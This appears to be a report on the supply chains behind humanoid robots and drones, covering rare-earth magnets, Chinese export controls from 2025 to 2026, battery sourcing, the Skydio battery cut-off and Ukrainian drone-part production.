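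In practice, the rare-earth magnets in robot motors are neodymium-iron-boron. The iron supplies most of the magnetism, and the neodymium keeps it pointing in one direction, which makes the magnet permanent. A good magnet of this type retains a field of about 1.3 tesla, while ferrite, the cheap ceramic in fridge magnets, retains about 0.4. Replacing the magnets in the elbow motor described earlier with ferrite, and changing nothing else, would reduce its torque from 0.5 newton-metres to about 0.15. To restore the torque, the servo drive would have to supply more than three times the current, and the windings would give off about ten times the heat.

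Heat can also permanently weaken the magnet. As a neodymium magnet warms, a weaker opposing field is enough to reverse part of its magnetism, and the windings produce such a field whenever the motor works hard. Standard grades are safe up to roughly 80°C, and a motor inside a closed limb can exceed that after heavy lifting. Magnet makers therefore add dysprosium or terbium, usually a few percent of the magnet's weight. These two "heavy" rare earths make the magnetism harder to reverse, which raises the limit to between 150 and 200°C, but they also reduce the magnet's strength slightly and are far scarcer than neodymium.

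The hotter a robot's motors run, the more dysprosium or terbium their magnets need. A designer can use less of these heavy rare earths, or none, by accepting shorter bursts of work or a heavier motor that stays cooler.

### From ore to motor

Most neodymium comes from hard rock, while most dysprosium and terbium comes from clays in southern China and Myanmar. Both kinds of ore contain many of the 17 rare earths mixed together. The elements behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating them is slow. A plant dissolves them in acid, stirs in an oily solvent that takes up some elements slightly more readily than others, and lets the two liquids settle apart. It repeats the mixing and settling hundreds of times in long rows of tanks.

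A strong electric current then turns the separated oxides into metal in baths of molten salt. Another furnace melts the metal with iron and boron into an alloy. The magnet maker grinds the alloy to a fine powder, presses it in a magnetic field so that the grains line up, bakes it into a solid block (sintering), then cuts, coats and magnetises the pieces. The motor maker fixes the magnets to a rotor.

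The International Energy Agency has estimated China's share of mining, refining and magnet making for 2024. The US Department of Energy's 2022 review of the magnet supply chain gives an older figure for the metal stage.

| Stage | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|
| Mining of magnet rare earths | about 60% (International Energy Agency) |
| Separation and refining | about 91% (International Energy Agency) |
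| Metal | about 90% in 2020 (Department of Energy) |
| Magnets | about 94% of sintered magnets (International Energy Agency); 90% of capacity for motor magnets (McKinsey) |
| Motors | no reliable figure, partly because many robot makers build their own |

China is harder to avoid than its share of mining suggests. Until the spring of 2025, the owner of the only large American rare-earth mine sent much of its output to China for separation. According to McKinsey, Japan and the United States each have 3 percent of the world's capacity to make motor magnets, and all other countries outside China together have 4 percent. Japanese magnet makers also buy much of their dysprosium from China, which until 2025 separated nearly all of the world's supply. A robot maker that switches to Japanese magnets may therefore still depend on Chinese refineries.

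### The licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. The rule applied to exports to all countries. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) describes how exporters had to apply case by case. Chinese law gives the commerce ministry 45 working days, or about nine weeks, to decide.

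Neodymium magnets without dysprosium or terbium needed no licence, but exports of all kinds of magnet fell sharply. According to Chinese customs data, exports dropped by roughly half from March to April, to about 2,600 tonnes, and halved again in May.

| Month | Magnet exports to all countries (tonnes) | To the United States (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,240 | 46 |
| June 2025 | 3,190 | 353 |
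| July 2025 | 5,580 | 619 |
| August 2025 | 6,150 | 590 |
| July 2026 | about 5,380 | about 640 |

Carmakers were the first to run out of magnets. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week in May, Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan, and the European car-parts association reported that several of its members' production lines had stopped. These stoppages came within two months of the rule, which suggests that the companies had only a few weeks' supply in stock.

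The United States then negotiated to restore its supply of magnets. At talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up the licences, and the United States agreed to lift its recent restrictions on exports to China, including those on chip-design software. Shipments recovered within weeks. China's leverage worked, but it isn't clear how much of the US concession was due to the magnets, since both sides also wanted to end a damaging tariff war.

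The evidence about robots is thinner. In April 2025 Elon Musk told investors that the magnet controls had affected production of Optimus. He said that Tesla was applying for a licence and that China wanted assurances that the magnets had no military use. He did not say how many robots were lost, but Tom's Hardware's *Tesla's robotics ambitions rest on the knife-edge of US-China trade relations* treats his remarks as proof that China can curtail Tesla's robot plans at will. Tesla had built only several hundred prototypes by the time the article appeared, so a wait of two or three months in 2025 can hardly have reduced output by more than a few hundred robots. The company was also still redesigning Optimus, which would have slowed production even without the controls.

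Stronger claims are common. According to an October 2026 article on China Money Network, a single licensing decision could halt an American robot maker's entire production line. Much of the article promotes REalloys, a company building a rare-earth supply chain in North America, and Tesla is the only robot maker it gives as an example. The claim is plausible, because a factory can't build motors without magnets, and the car plants showed how quickly a shortage can stop production. No humanoid maker has yet had a production line large enough to test the claim.

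### The rules of October 2025 and their suspension

On 9 October 2025 China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) published a much broader package of export controls, made up of six notices by the law firm Pillsbury's count. One notice added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the list of controlled elements. Another covered lithium batteries and graphite.

In its most far-reaching notice, *商务部公告2025第61号* (2025), MOFCOM claimed authority over trade between other countries. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain listed foreign-made goods if Chinese rare-earth materials made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. The same applied to listed goods that a foreign factory made with Chinese technology for mining, separation, metal making, magnet making or recycling, even if none of the material came from China. The ministry would in principle refuse licences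 for military users. It would individually review applications connected with advanced chips or with AI research of potential military use.

It is uncertain how Beijing would have enforced this. A motor shipped from South Korea to Texas doesn't pass through Chinese customs, so the ministry would have had to rely on declarations by foreign exporters and threaten to cut off any that lied. That threat might well work on a company with no other source of dysprosium, but it would be weaker against one that bought a few magnets through a distributor.

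MOFCOM's *商务部 海关总署公告2025年第56号* (2025), a less prominent notice, may matter more in the long run. It covers the equipment used in rare-earth refineries, including extraction tanks with mixing chambers of 0.5 to 14.2 cubic metres, roasting kilns up to 80 metres long, and the stirrers and electric motors for precipitation tanks. Denying this equipment to foreign buyers would lengthen the replacement time by making rival refineries slower to build, though it would not affect the immediate supply of magnets.

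Beijing suspended most of the package before it took effect. Trump had threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, and he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a truce at a summit in South Korea. Under the truce, Washington also paused a new rule extending its export blacklists to subsidiaries. MOFCOM's *商务部、海关总署公告2025年第70号* (2025) suspended all six notices until 10 November 2026.

Published accounts give different end dates for the current suspension, probably because there are two suspensions. On 9 November 2026 the ministry extended the pause on the October package until 10 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists the same six notices that the ministry had suspended a year earlier. Two weeks after the 9 November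 extension, the ministry extended the pause on part of an older rule, Notice 46 of 2024, until 27 January 2027. That rule concerns gallium, germanium, antimony, very hard materials and graphite, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), and is unrelated to magnets.

| Chinese rule | What it restricts | Position on 5 December 2026 |
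|---|---|---|
| Licences of April 2025 | Seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and magnets containing them | In force |
| Package of October 2025 | Foreign-made goods with Chinese rare earths, refinery equipment, technology, five more elements, some battery and very hard materials | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Notice 46 of 2024, second clause | Gallium, germanium, antimony, very hard materials and graphite for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
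| Notice 46 of 2024, first clause | Dual-use items for US military users | In force |

The export licence requirement matters most to robot makers, and the US–China trade truce did not remove it. The White House announced in November 2025 that China would issue general licences, which cover many shipments at once, and said this removed the controls in practice. But China's commerce ministry can decline to renew a general licence. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the ban on supplying American military users also remains, so a humanoid company that wins a defence contract may put its magnet supply at risk.

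### Selective pressure in 2026

Hsiao (2026) reports in *China's magnet exports hit record highs* that China's magnet exports reached a record in the first half of 2026. But shipments to the United States remained restricted, and Beijing also restricted sales to Japan from January, during a diplomatic dispute over Taiwan.

Such pressure can fall mostly on one country. In July, China's rare-earth magnet exports to Japan fell 52.2 percent from a year earlier, to 111 tonnes, while its magnet exports worldwide fell only 3.6 percent, according to customs figures in News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. Japan had taken about 4 percent of China's magnet exports a year earlier but accounted for some 60 percent of the decline. In August, shipments to Japan almost doubled to 212 tonnes, still 17.1 percent below August 2025, according to China Economic Review's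 *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026).

Exports to the United States fell too. In August, the month before Xi visited Washington, they were 512 tonnes, 13 percent less than a year earlier and 20 percent less than in July, according to MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026). The fall may have been political, but monthly totals also vary for ordinary reasons, such as a few large orders or customers running down stock. Customs figures combine magnets that need a licence with magnets that don't, so they can't show how many applications the ministry refused. Shipments of rare-earth materials dropped 8.7 percent by weight in the first ten months of 2026, according to Prime's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026). That drop is even harder to interpret, because it could reflect restriction,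 weaker demand, or factories in China turning more of the material into magnets before export.

### How much magnet a million robots need

Chinese brokers commonly assume that an Optimus contains 3.5 kilograms of neodymium magnets, and other estimates for humanoids range from about 2 to 4 kilograms. China Money Network reports about 30 motors per humanoid, so 3.5 kilograms would be just under 120 grams per motor. The figure is rough, and a robot with small hands and light legs would need less.

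1,000,000 robots × 3.5 kilograms = 3,500 tonnes

World output of rare-earth magnets is around 250,000 tonnes a year. A million humanoids, many times the number made worldwide in 2025, would take about 1.4 percent of that. China Money Network attributes to Goldman Sachs a forecast of 6.5 million robots a year in 2035, which would need about 23,000 tonnes, or 9 percent of today's output. Cars, wind turbines, air conditioners and electronics use nearly all the rest.

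The supply of heavy rare earths is somewhat tighter. If the magnets contain 3 percent dysprosium, a million robots would need 105 tonnes of it. That is roughly 4 or 5 percent of world output, which is probably between 2,000 and 3,000 tonnes a year.

Robots are therefore too small a market to cause a general shortage soon, but if someone else causes one, a robot maker can better afford higher magnet prices than a carmaker can. The magnets in a humanoid cost $350 at $100 a kilogram, which is a high price for Chinese magnets. If the robot sells for $50,000, its maker could pay five times as much for them and add less than 3 percent to the robot's price. It could outbid almost any maker of washing machines or cheap cars for magnets made in Japan and the United States, as long as the sellers had some left over and the robot maker's government didn't reserve them for the armed forces.

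At August's rate, the United States imports about 6,100 tonnes of Chinese magnets a year, and a million American-built humanoids would need more than half of that. An American government could hardly hide an industry that size from the Chinese officials who grant export licences. Exporters have to state who will use the magnets, so the ministry could supply General Motors and refuse Tesla's robot division, at almost no cost to Chinese magnet makers.

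This selectivity, together with control of dysprosium and terbium, gives China its leverage over robot motors. All four conditions hold: supply is concentrated, new plants take years to build, officials can identify the buyer through the licence system, and the lost sales are tiny. China exported roughly 58,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024 for about $3 billion, out of total exports of more than $3.5 trillion. The damage to Beijing comes later, if its customers take the warning and find other suppliers.

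### New mines, refineries and magnet plants

Customers have found other suppliers before. In 2010, during a dispute over a collision at sea, China held up rare-earth shipments to Japan. Japan responded by financing the Australian company Lynas, which mines in Western Australia and refines in Malaysia. Over the following decade, Japan cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent, but it was still exposed to disruptions in Chinese supply in 2026.

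Lynas produced about 6,600 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium oxide in the year to June 2025. Praseodymium is a neighbouring element that magnet makers use with neodymium. Magnets are about 30 percent rare earth by weight, so this is enough for up to 19,000 tonnes of magnets before waste, or five million humanoids. In May 2025 Lynas also became the first company outside China to separate dysprosium commercially, and it began separating terbium in June, though its early output of both was small.

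Magnet factories are in shorter supply than the oxide they use. MP Materials, which owns the large Mountain Pass mine in California, designed its first magnet factory, in Texas, to make about 1,000 tonnes a year. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to become the company's largest shareholder, guarantee it a minimum price for neodymium and praseodymium, and support a second factory. The company plans to open the second factory in 2028 and to make a total of 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Neo Performance Materials of Canada opened a plant in Estonia in 2025 with an initial capacity of 2,000 tonnes a year, and the German company Vacuumschmelze built one of similar size in South Carolina.

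If all of them reached full output, they would make 14,000 tonnes a year. That is less than 6 percent of world production but enough for four million humanoids. But most of it already has other customers. Apple, General Motors and the Department of Defense are in line for MP's magnets. A robot company without a contract could have to wait until well after 2028.

Brazil could help supply dysprosium. Serra Verde, which mines the type of clay that supplies most heavy rare earths, is expected to produce 5,000 tonnes of mixed oxides a year and aims for 6,500 by 2027, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *Ministry of Commerce*. The US government's development bank has offered it $565 million in financing, with an option to buy a minority stake. However, most of the 5,000 tonnes will be other elements, and someone outside China still has to separate out the dysprosium.

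Beijing has tried to slow American rare-earth projects. In June 2026, after Washington expanded its list of Chinese military companies, Beijing put ten American entities on its export control list, including MP Materials and the would-be magnet maker USA Rare Earth. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* calls the listing largely symbolic for magnet exports but expects it to raise the projects' costs and delay them. The listing can do little harm to a new refinery that has already installed its tanks and kilns, but it could do more to a company still ordering equipment.

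### Stockpiles, and motors bought whole

The US government's planned $12 billion stockpile of critical materials would last about 60 days, according to Tom's Hardware. That would cover most of the wait for one slow licence application, but very little of the time until a new factory opened if the licence were refused.

A robot maker could do better by keeping its own reserve of magnets. An assembler that makes 12,000 humanoids a year needs 42 tonnes of magnets, which would cost about $4 million at $100 a kilogram. A year's reserve would therefore cost less than 1 percent of its annual sales, and magnets keep well if their coating stays intact. But a redesign can make the stored magnets unusable, as it can with screws. The ministry can also prevent a reserve from building up by granting licences only for the quantities needed for current production.

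Importing finished parts is another way round the licences. The law firm Pillsbury notes that China's April 2025 rules exempt electronic components and electronic products made by further processing of permanent magnets. If customs officers accept a complete motor as such a component, an American company could import it without a licence while still waiting for one to import the same magnets separately. This would keep the company's assembly line running but move motor production to China. Beijing could then end the exemption with another notice once foreign customers had closed their own motor plants.

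### Doing without heavy rare earths, or without magnets

Magnet makers can cut their use of heavy rare earths by half or more with a method called grain-boundary diffusion. In the older method, they melt dysprosium into the whole alloy. In grain-boundary diffusion, they coat a finished magnet with dysprosium or terbium and heat it, so that the metal diffuses inwards along the boundaries between the grains. Demagnetisation usually starts at those boundaries, so a small amount there gives most of the protection. The method works best in thin magnets, which suits small robot motors.

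Some magnets need no dysprosium. In 2016 Honda and Daido Steel announced one for the motor of a hybrid car, with much finer grains that let it resist heat without the element. Magnets like this fall outside China's April 2025 export licences. The October package, had it taken effect, would have required licences for those made abroad with Chinese magnet technology and listed in the notice. For humanoids, low-dysprosium magnets are probably the most useful response to the licences, because engineers can often fit them into an existing motor and then limit how hot it runs, though the robot may have to pause more often or lift less.

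Removing the rare earths altogether adds far more weight. Ferrite magnets produce less than a third of the field of rare-earth magnets, so a motor needs roughly three times the volume to produce the same torque at the same current density. Suppose a humanoid has 30 motors that weigh 300 grams each, or 9 kilograms in all. At three times the size, they would weigh up to 27 kilograms. The extra 18 kilograms would sit in the limbs, so the hips and knees would need still more torque to carry it, and the battery would drain sooner. The actual increase might be smaller, because a weaker field needs less iron around it, and designers can spin a small motor faster and use a reducer with a higher ratio.

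Induction and reluctance motors have no permanent magnets. An induction motor creates its second magnetic field by driving currents through the rotor, which is the hardest part to cool, and those currents waste energy as heat. A reluctance motor pulls on a shaped piece of steel, which makes it cheap and tough but less smooth at the low speeds a robot's hand uses for its finest work. Both are well established in pumps, fans and some electric cars. A factory arm stands on a concrete floor and draws its power from the wall, so an extra 10 kilograms of motor in its base would matter little. An embargo on magnets would therefore threaten humanoids much more than the heavy joints of ordinary industrial robots.

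## Batteries and the restrictions on drone parts

Humanoids, robot dogs and drones have to carry batteries, unlike factory arms, and Chinese companies make most of the world's lithium-ion batteries. In October 2024 Beijing used that position against Skydio, the largest US drone maker, by cutting it off from its only battery supplier. Skydio needed far fewer batteries than a carmaker does, but it still spent months rationing them.

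### What a mobile robot needs from its battery

Tesla and Figure AI have each described humanoids with batteries of about 2.3 kilowatt-hours (kWh). With a battery of roughly that size, say 2 kWh, a robot that uses 500 watts on average can work for four hours. A good nickel-based battery pack stores about 200 watt-hours per kilogram, including its casing, so a 2 kWh pack would weigh about 10 kilograms. Doubling the working time would add another 10 kilograms for the legs to carry.

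The battery must also supply short bursts of high power. A humanoid getting up with a load might draw 5 kilowatts for a second or two, which would empty the battery in 24 minutes if it continued. Relative to its capacity, an electric car's 65 kWh battery drains just as fast when the car accelerates at about 160 kilowatts, so cells designed for cars can usually handle a humanoid's movements.

Drones drain their batteries faster than humanoids do because they need constant power to stay in the air. Skydio's X10 flies for up to 40 minutes on 156 watt-hours, so relative to its capacity, its battery discharges about six times as fast as the humanoid's does on average. The small attack drones used in Ukraine may empty theirs in ten minutes. They need cells built for high power, which generally hold less energy per kilogram.

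Batteries also pose a fire risk. If a cell overheats or a fall crushes it, reactions inside can produce heat faster than the cell can lose it, and the resulting fire may spread to neighbouring cells. Lithium iron phosphate (LFP) cells are harder to ignite than nickel-based ones and can be recharged more times, but a 2 kWh pack would weigh about 14 kilograms instead of 10. China makes nearly all LFP cells, so a robot maker that chooses them for safety becomes more dependent on Chinese suppliers.

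### Who makes the cells

Car batteries dominate the market. Carmakers installed 1,187 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of them in 2025, according to SNE Research figures published by the Internet Info Agency (2026). A gigawatt-hour is a million kilowatt-hours. The market shares below come mostly from EVMagz, which also uses SNE's data. Shares for makers ranked below LG cover January to November.

| Maker | Country | Share of car batteries installed worldwide, 2025 |
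|---|---|---|
| CATL | China | 39.2% |
| BYD | China | 16.4% |
| LG Energy Solution | South Korea | 9.2% |
| CALB | China | 4.9% |
| Gotion | China | 4.3% |
| SK On | South Korea | 3.9% |
| Panasonic | Japan | 3.7% |
| Eve Energy | China | 2.7% |
| Svolt | China | 2.6% |
| Samsung SDI | South Korea | 2.6% |

The six Chinese companies in the table have a combined share of about 70 percent. CATL's share rose to 39.9 percent in the first half of 2026, while LG's fell to 8.6 percent, according to *CATL Leads with 39.9% as Global EV Battery Installs Rise*.

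These figures include China's huge car market, where foreign cell makers sell little. Asia Business Daily's *CATL Approaches 30% Market Share Outside China* reports that the three Korean companies had 37.2 percent of the battery market for cars sold outside China in the first eleven months of 2025. That share was 6.8 percentage points lower than a year earlier but still amounted to about 154 GWh. An American or European robot maker that lost its Chinese cells could seek replacements from several other large companies.

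It would not need much from them:

1,000,000 robots × 2 kWh = 2,000,000 kWh = 2 GWh

2,000,000 kWh ÷ 65 kWh per car ≈ 31,000 cars

Carmakers install that much battery capacity in about 15 hours, and LG alone supplies it every week. Even the 6.5 million robots a year in the Goldman Sachs forecast would need only 13 GWh, about 1 percent of the 2025 total, but they would use 9 percent of today's magnets.

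### Why a car's cells may not fit

Robots can use battery factories built for cars only if those factories make cells of a suitable size. A robot running at 48 volts needs 13 nickel-based cells in series, because each supplies about 3.7 volts. A large flat car cell may hold 550 watt-hours, so 13 of them would hold more than 7 kWh, several times too much for a humanoid. Small cylindrical 21700 cells hold about 18 watt-hours each, so a battery with nine parallel strings of 13, or 117 cells, holds 2.1 kWh.

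Some carmakers, notably Tesla, use cylindrical cells too, and Panasonic makes them in Nevada and Kansas. Panasonic's 3.7 percent share is about 44 GWh a year, and a million humanoids would need less than 5 percent of that. A US humanoid maker could therefore buy domestic cells if Panasonic had some to spare or the maker paid enough to get them.

Besides cells, a battery pack needs electronics that measure each group of cells and disconnect them when something goes wrong. The pack also has to fit the robot's torso and carry away heat. Changing the cells means retuning the electronics and repeating safety tests, including the United Nations tests that lithium batteries must pass before they can be shipped. Skydio's packs also have their own software. DroneXL (2025) reported that a January 2025 Skydio update addressed a rare power problem and included a mandatory step for the batteries.

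### Graphite, cathodes and the rules of October 2025

Korean and Japanese battery makers are less independent of China than the market shares suggest. Charging a lithium-ion battery moves lithium from the cathode, usually a compound of nickel or iron phosphate, to the anode, usually graphite. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2024 that China had nearly 90 percent of the world's capacity to make cathode material and more than 97 percent of its capacity to make anode material.

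Japanese cell makers, including Panasonic, rely heavily on artificial graphite from China, according to Shanghai Metals Market (SMM). In an analysis of Beijing's 2026 restrictions on Japan, SMM warned that these companies might have to run their factories below capacity if they could not find other graphite. A robot maker that switches from CATL to Panasonic may therefore still be exposed to Beijing's restrictions, as it would be if it bought Japanese magnets made with Chinese dysprosium.

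The quantities are again small: a battery needs roughly a kilogram of graphite per kWh, so a million humanoids would need about 2,000 tonnes, against world production of more than two million. But a robot maker can't solve the problem by storing graphite itself, because the cell maker has to hold the stock. The cell maker would also have to qualify any new material, which commonly takes a year or more because small differences in the graphite affect how fast a cell ages.

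China's October 2025 package included a notice on batteries, No. 58. As Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies* summarises it, exporters would have needed licences for:

- lithium-ion batteries that store at least 300 watt-hours per kilogram
- LFP cathode material and the precursors of nickel-based cathodes
- artificial graphite anodes, and anodes that mix graphite types
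- equipment for making batteries and graphite materials

Beijing suspended the notice on 7 November 2025, one day before it was due to take effect, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement No. 58 of 2025* (2025). Like the rest of the package, it is still suspended.

Most robot batteries would not have needed a licence even if the notice had taken effect. The photography retailer Adorama lists the X10's battery at 156.17 watt-hours and 707.6 grams, or 221 watt-hours per kilogram. The cells alone would store somewhat more per kilogram, since that weight includes the casing and electronics, but probably not 300 watt-hours. The notice would have mattered more to Korean and Japanese cell makers, because it covered their anodes, and to anyone building a new anode plant with Chinese equipment. In *China's move to impose export control on graphite anodes*, SMM predicted that anode prices would rise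 for a time and that companies would build battery supply chains abroad faster.

China's older export restrictions remain. It had already imposed controls on natural graphite, LFP cathode material and lithium processing technology, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China extends export controls to lithium ion batteries and battery materials*. In July 2025 it also restricted exports of some technology for making battery cathodes, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports. A Korean company can still buy Chinese cathode material under licence but may find it harder to buy the technology to make its own.

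### American rules on military batteries

Washington is also restricting part of this trade. A law that Congress passed in 2023 bars the Pentagon from buying batteries made by six Chinese companies, including CATL and BYD, from October 2027. Congress has since gone further, according to Robotics Press' *Deep Signal*, a trade newsletter, which says a drone needs batteries made outside China or by companies that Washington has not blacklisted to comply with the defence procurement rules. The newsletter names five American companies responding to this demand but, in its assessment, together they have reached only prototypes or limited production.

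American makers of civilian drones can in some cases still use Chinese batteries, motors and frames, according to UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural extension service. A humanoid company that sells to both warehouses and the army may end up using two battery suppliers or paying for non-Chinese batteries in all its robots.

### How China cut off Skydio

Skydio assembles its drones in California and sells them to police forces, utilities and armies. By 2024 it had moved most of its parts supply out of China, but it still bought every battery from Dongguan Poweramp, a subsidiary of the Japanese company TDK with a factory in southern China.

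China sanctioned Skydio on 11 October 2024, freezing its assets in China and barring Chinese companies from certain transactions with it (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In DroneXL's *Skydio’s Adam Bry Says DJI Tried To Buy The Company In 2014* (2026), Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, recalls that officials then visited the company's remaining Chinese suppliers and made them stop selling to it. A supplier's Japanese ownership made no difference, because its factory was within reach of Chinese officials. Beijing did not need an export rule for batteries, since it was acting against a named customer.

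Beijing's stated reason for sanctioning Skydio was that it sold drones to Taiwan, where the company said its only customer was the National Fire Agency. In The Verge's *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*, Bry later said he thought the real reason was American action against DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the drone market. He has an obvious interest in that explanation, but Chang and Wu's *US drone maker Skydio faces battery crisis amid China sanctions* reports that industry observers also suspected Beijing wanted to strengthen DJI.

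Bry wrote in *China's Sanctions on Skydio* that Skydio had a substantial stock of batteries. Its engineers were already working with possible new suppliers. On 30 October, Bry told customers that each new drone would come with only one battery and that he expected no new supply until the spring. To compensate customers, Skydio extended the warranty and software licence until it could deliver the rest of the kit.

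Rationing works well for a product that normally comes with spares. If customers usually received three batteries with each drone, supplying only one would make the stock last three times as long without stopping the assembly line. The burden fell on customers, because a police force with one battery has to land its drone after 40 minutes and wait for the battery to charge. The shortage also came at a bad time for Ukraine, which had already received more than 1,000 Skydio drones, according to DroneXL (2024), and had asked for thousands of X10s, according to Engadget's *China sanctions US drone maker Skydio in ongoing trade war*.

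Skydio needed very few battery cells. Defense Tech Signals, a newsletter, reports that its factory can make up to 2,000 drones a month. With one battery per drone, a month's output would need 312 kWh of cells, about as much as five electric cars, or about 20 cars with four batteries per drone. Lithium-ion cells were plentiful, but Skydio needed a finished pack that fitted the X10, weighed little and was safe to fly over people. It also had to persuade a cell maker to take a small order from a company under Chinese sanctions.

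### How long the replacement took

Spring 2025 was five to eight months after the sanctions of 11 October 2024. In late February 2025, four and a half months after the sanctions, DroneXL still described the halt in Chinese supplies as a problem for Skydio. *Mark Valentine on How Sanctions Made Skydio Supply Chain Independent* (Forisha, 2025) summarises an interview from August 2025, ten and a half months after the sanctions, in which a Skydio executive described complete independence from Chinese suppliers.

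The replacement therefore probably took between five and ten months. On 3 July 2025, a customer who had bought a spare X10 battery from Adorama praised its fast delivery. This suggests that the shortage had eased by then, though it may only mean that one shop had a few in stock. Bry's forecast seems to have been about right, or a few months too optimistic. A company that only started looking for a supplier on the day of the embargo would have waited longer.

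Bry told The Verge that all of Skydio's direct suppliers of critical components were now outside China, with many parts coming from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. But he said a company could not trace every material or minor circuit-board part further down the chain, and that anyone claiming to have no Chinese content was deluded. The source of the graphite in the new batteries is the kind of detail he said a company might not be able to trace.

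The embargo hurt Skydio but achieved little else. The company kept its Taiwanese business and raised $170 million a month later, and by April 2026 its valuation had doubled to $4.4 billion. The American government later barred new DJI models anyway. In the magnet dispute of 2025, China threatened whole car industries and obtained concessions within two months. A shortage at one drone company put little pressure on the American government to negotiate, though it was a reason to subsidise alternatives.

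Drone start-ups are turning to a Pentagon-backed battery meant to avoid Chinese supply, according to The Information's *Startups Gravitate to a New, Pentagon-backed Battery to Bypass China's Chokehold*. If several companies adopt the same pack, a second factory can replace the first without anyone having to redesign a drone. The Pentagon is also providing $820 million for the American drone maker PDW to expand component production, according to TechRadar's *America pours $820 million into homegrown drone parts*.

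### China's controls on drone parts

Defense Tech Signals estimates that DJI has 80 to 90 percent of the world drone market. The figure depends on whether one counts units or revenue and whether one includes military drones, but DJI's customers have no other supplier of similar size. The Chinese workshops that grew up around consumer drones also sell motors, flight controllers, cameras and batteries separately, so a foreign drone maker may depend on China even if it competes with DJI.

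Beijing has restricted more exports of drones and their parts each year. In September 2023 it began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, lasers and communications equipment. A year later it extended the requirement to some infrared cameras and precise motion sensors, and banned the export of any civilian drone for military use. On 5 August 2026 it ordered a strict case-by-case review of listed drones, key components and technology bound for the United States, and excluded them from simplified licensing, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026).

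The current list took effect on 18 November 2026. The Central Military Commission's equipment department issued it jointly with the commerce ministry and customs, as Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026) reports. Chen (2026), in *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*, gives the thresholds:

| Item | Chinese rule since 18 November 2026 |
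|---|---|
| Drones that fly beyond the operator's sight for three hours or more | Licence |
| Drones that fly beyond the operator's sight for 30 minutes to three hours and can handle gusts of 46.3 km/h | Certificate before each shipment, with a simpler procedure |
| Autopilots specially designed for drones | Licence |
| Drone engines above 16 kilowatts of continuous power | Licence |
| Radio equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten drones | Licence |

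A camera drone that flies for 40 minutes in strong wind would fall in the second row. Its exporter could use the simpler procedure to ship it to Brazil but presumably not to the United States, because the August rule still excludes American buyers. Ordinary small motors are far below the 16-kilowatt threshold. The rule on autopilots could cover more parts, since every quadcopter needs a flight controller to stay level, but that depends largely on how customs officers distinguish a specially designed autopilot from a hobbyist's circuit board.

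### What happened to Ukrainian production

Ukraine is the largest test of such controls. Its forces rely on first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using video goggles and usually crashes into the target. These drones cost a few hundred dollars each, and in the early years of the war manufacturers bought almost all the parts for them in China.

DJI stopped selling in Ukraine and Russia in 2022, but both armies kept flying its drones, which they bought through dealers in other countries. Ukrainian manufacturers bought parts the same way, often through companies in the European Union. In May 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that China had stopped selling DJI's Mavic drones to Ukraine while still supplying Russia. The Chinese government denied favouring either side.

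The controls did not stop production. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. Manufacturers complained of higher prices and longer waits for motors, flight controllers and thermal cameras. It is hard to say how much of this the controls caused, because Ukraine and Russia were also competing for the same parts and ordering several times as many as before.

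Buyers could bear the higher prices because the parts were so cheap. Suppose a $450 drone has four motors at $12 each. If a middleman doubles the price of the motors, the drone costs $48 more, or about 11 percent, and an army that needs the drone will pay that. The seller in China may never learn where the motors went, which makes it very hard to meet the third condition for leverage, knowing the final user.

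Ukrainian companies also started to make their own parts, beginning with easy ones such as frames, which need little more than carbon-fibre sheet and a cutting machine. Motors took longer. In March 2025, 18 months after China's first controls, the manufacturer Vyriy delivered a first batch of 1,000 FPV drones with Ukrainian-made components. Motor-G, the largest Ukrainian motor maker, reported making about 100,000 motors a month that year, enough for 25,000 quadcopters. That is about 7 percent of the 375,000 a month required by the ministry's target.

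"Ukrainian-made" parts also often contain imported components. A motor wound in Ukraine usually still contains Chinese magnets, and a battery pack assembled there usually contains imported cells. Many chips, camera sensors and carbon-fibre sheets come from China too. Local production protected the army from a cut-off of finished motors, but much less from a cut-off of magnets.

The 18 months are a poor measure of how long it would take to replace Chinese parts, because those parts never stopped arriving. Ukrainian companies had a reason to build motor factories but could keep buying from China while they did. Under a complete embargo, they would have had more money and urgency, but Ukraine would also have been short hundreds of thousands of drones each month.

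### How far drones are a guide to humanoids

Skydio's experience is probably a fair guide to humanoid batteries. A young American humanoid company would also use its own pack, order small quantities and perhaps rely on one supplier. But a robot on the ground can carry a heavier battery than a drone can, so the company's engineers could accept a wider range of cells, and in a factory the robot could run from a cable. The company might wait five to ten months for a replacement pack, or less if it had already qualified a second supplier.

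A robot manufacturer would have less room to ration batteries than a drone manufacturer. If it normally supplied two with each robot, so that one could charge while the other was in use, it could cut back to one, but it couldn't cut back at all if it normally supplied only one.

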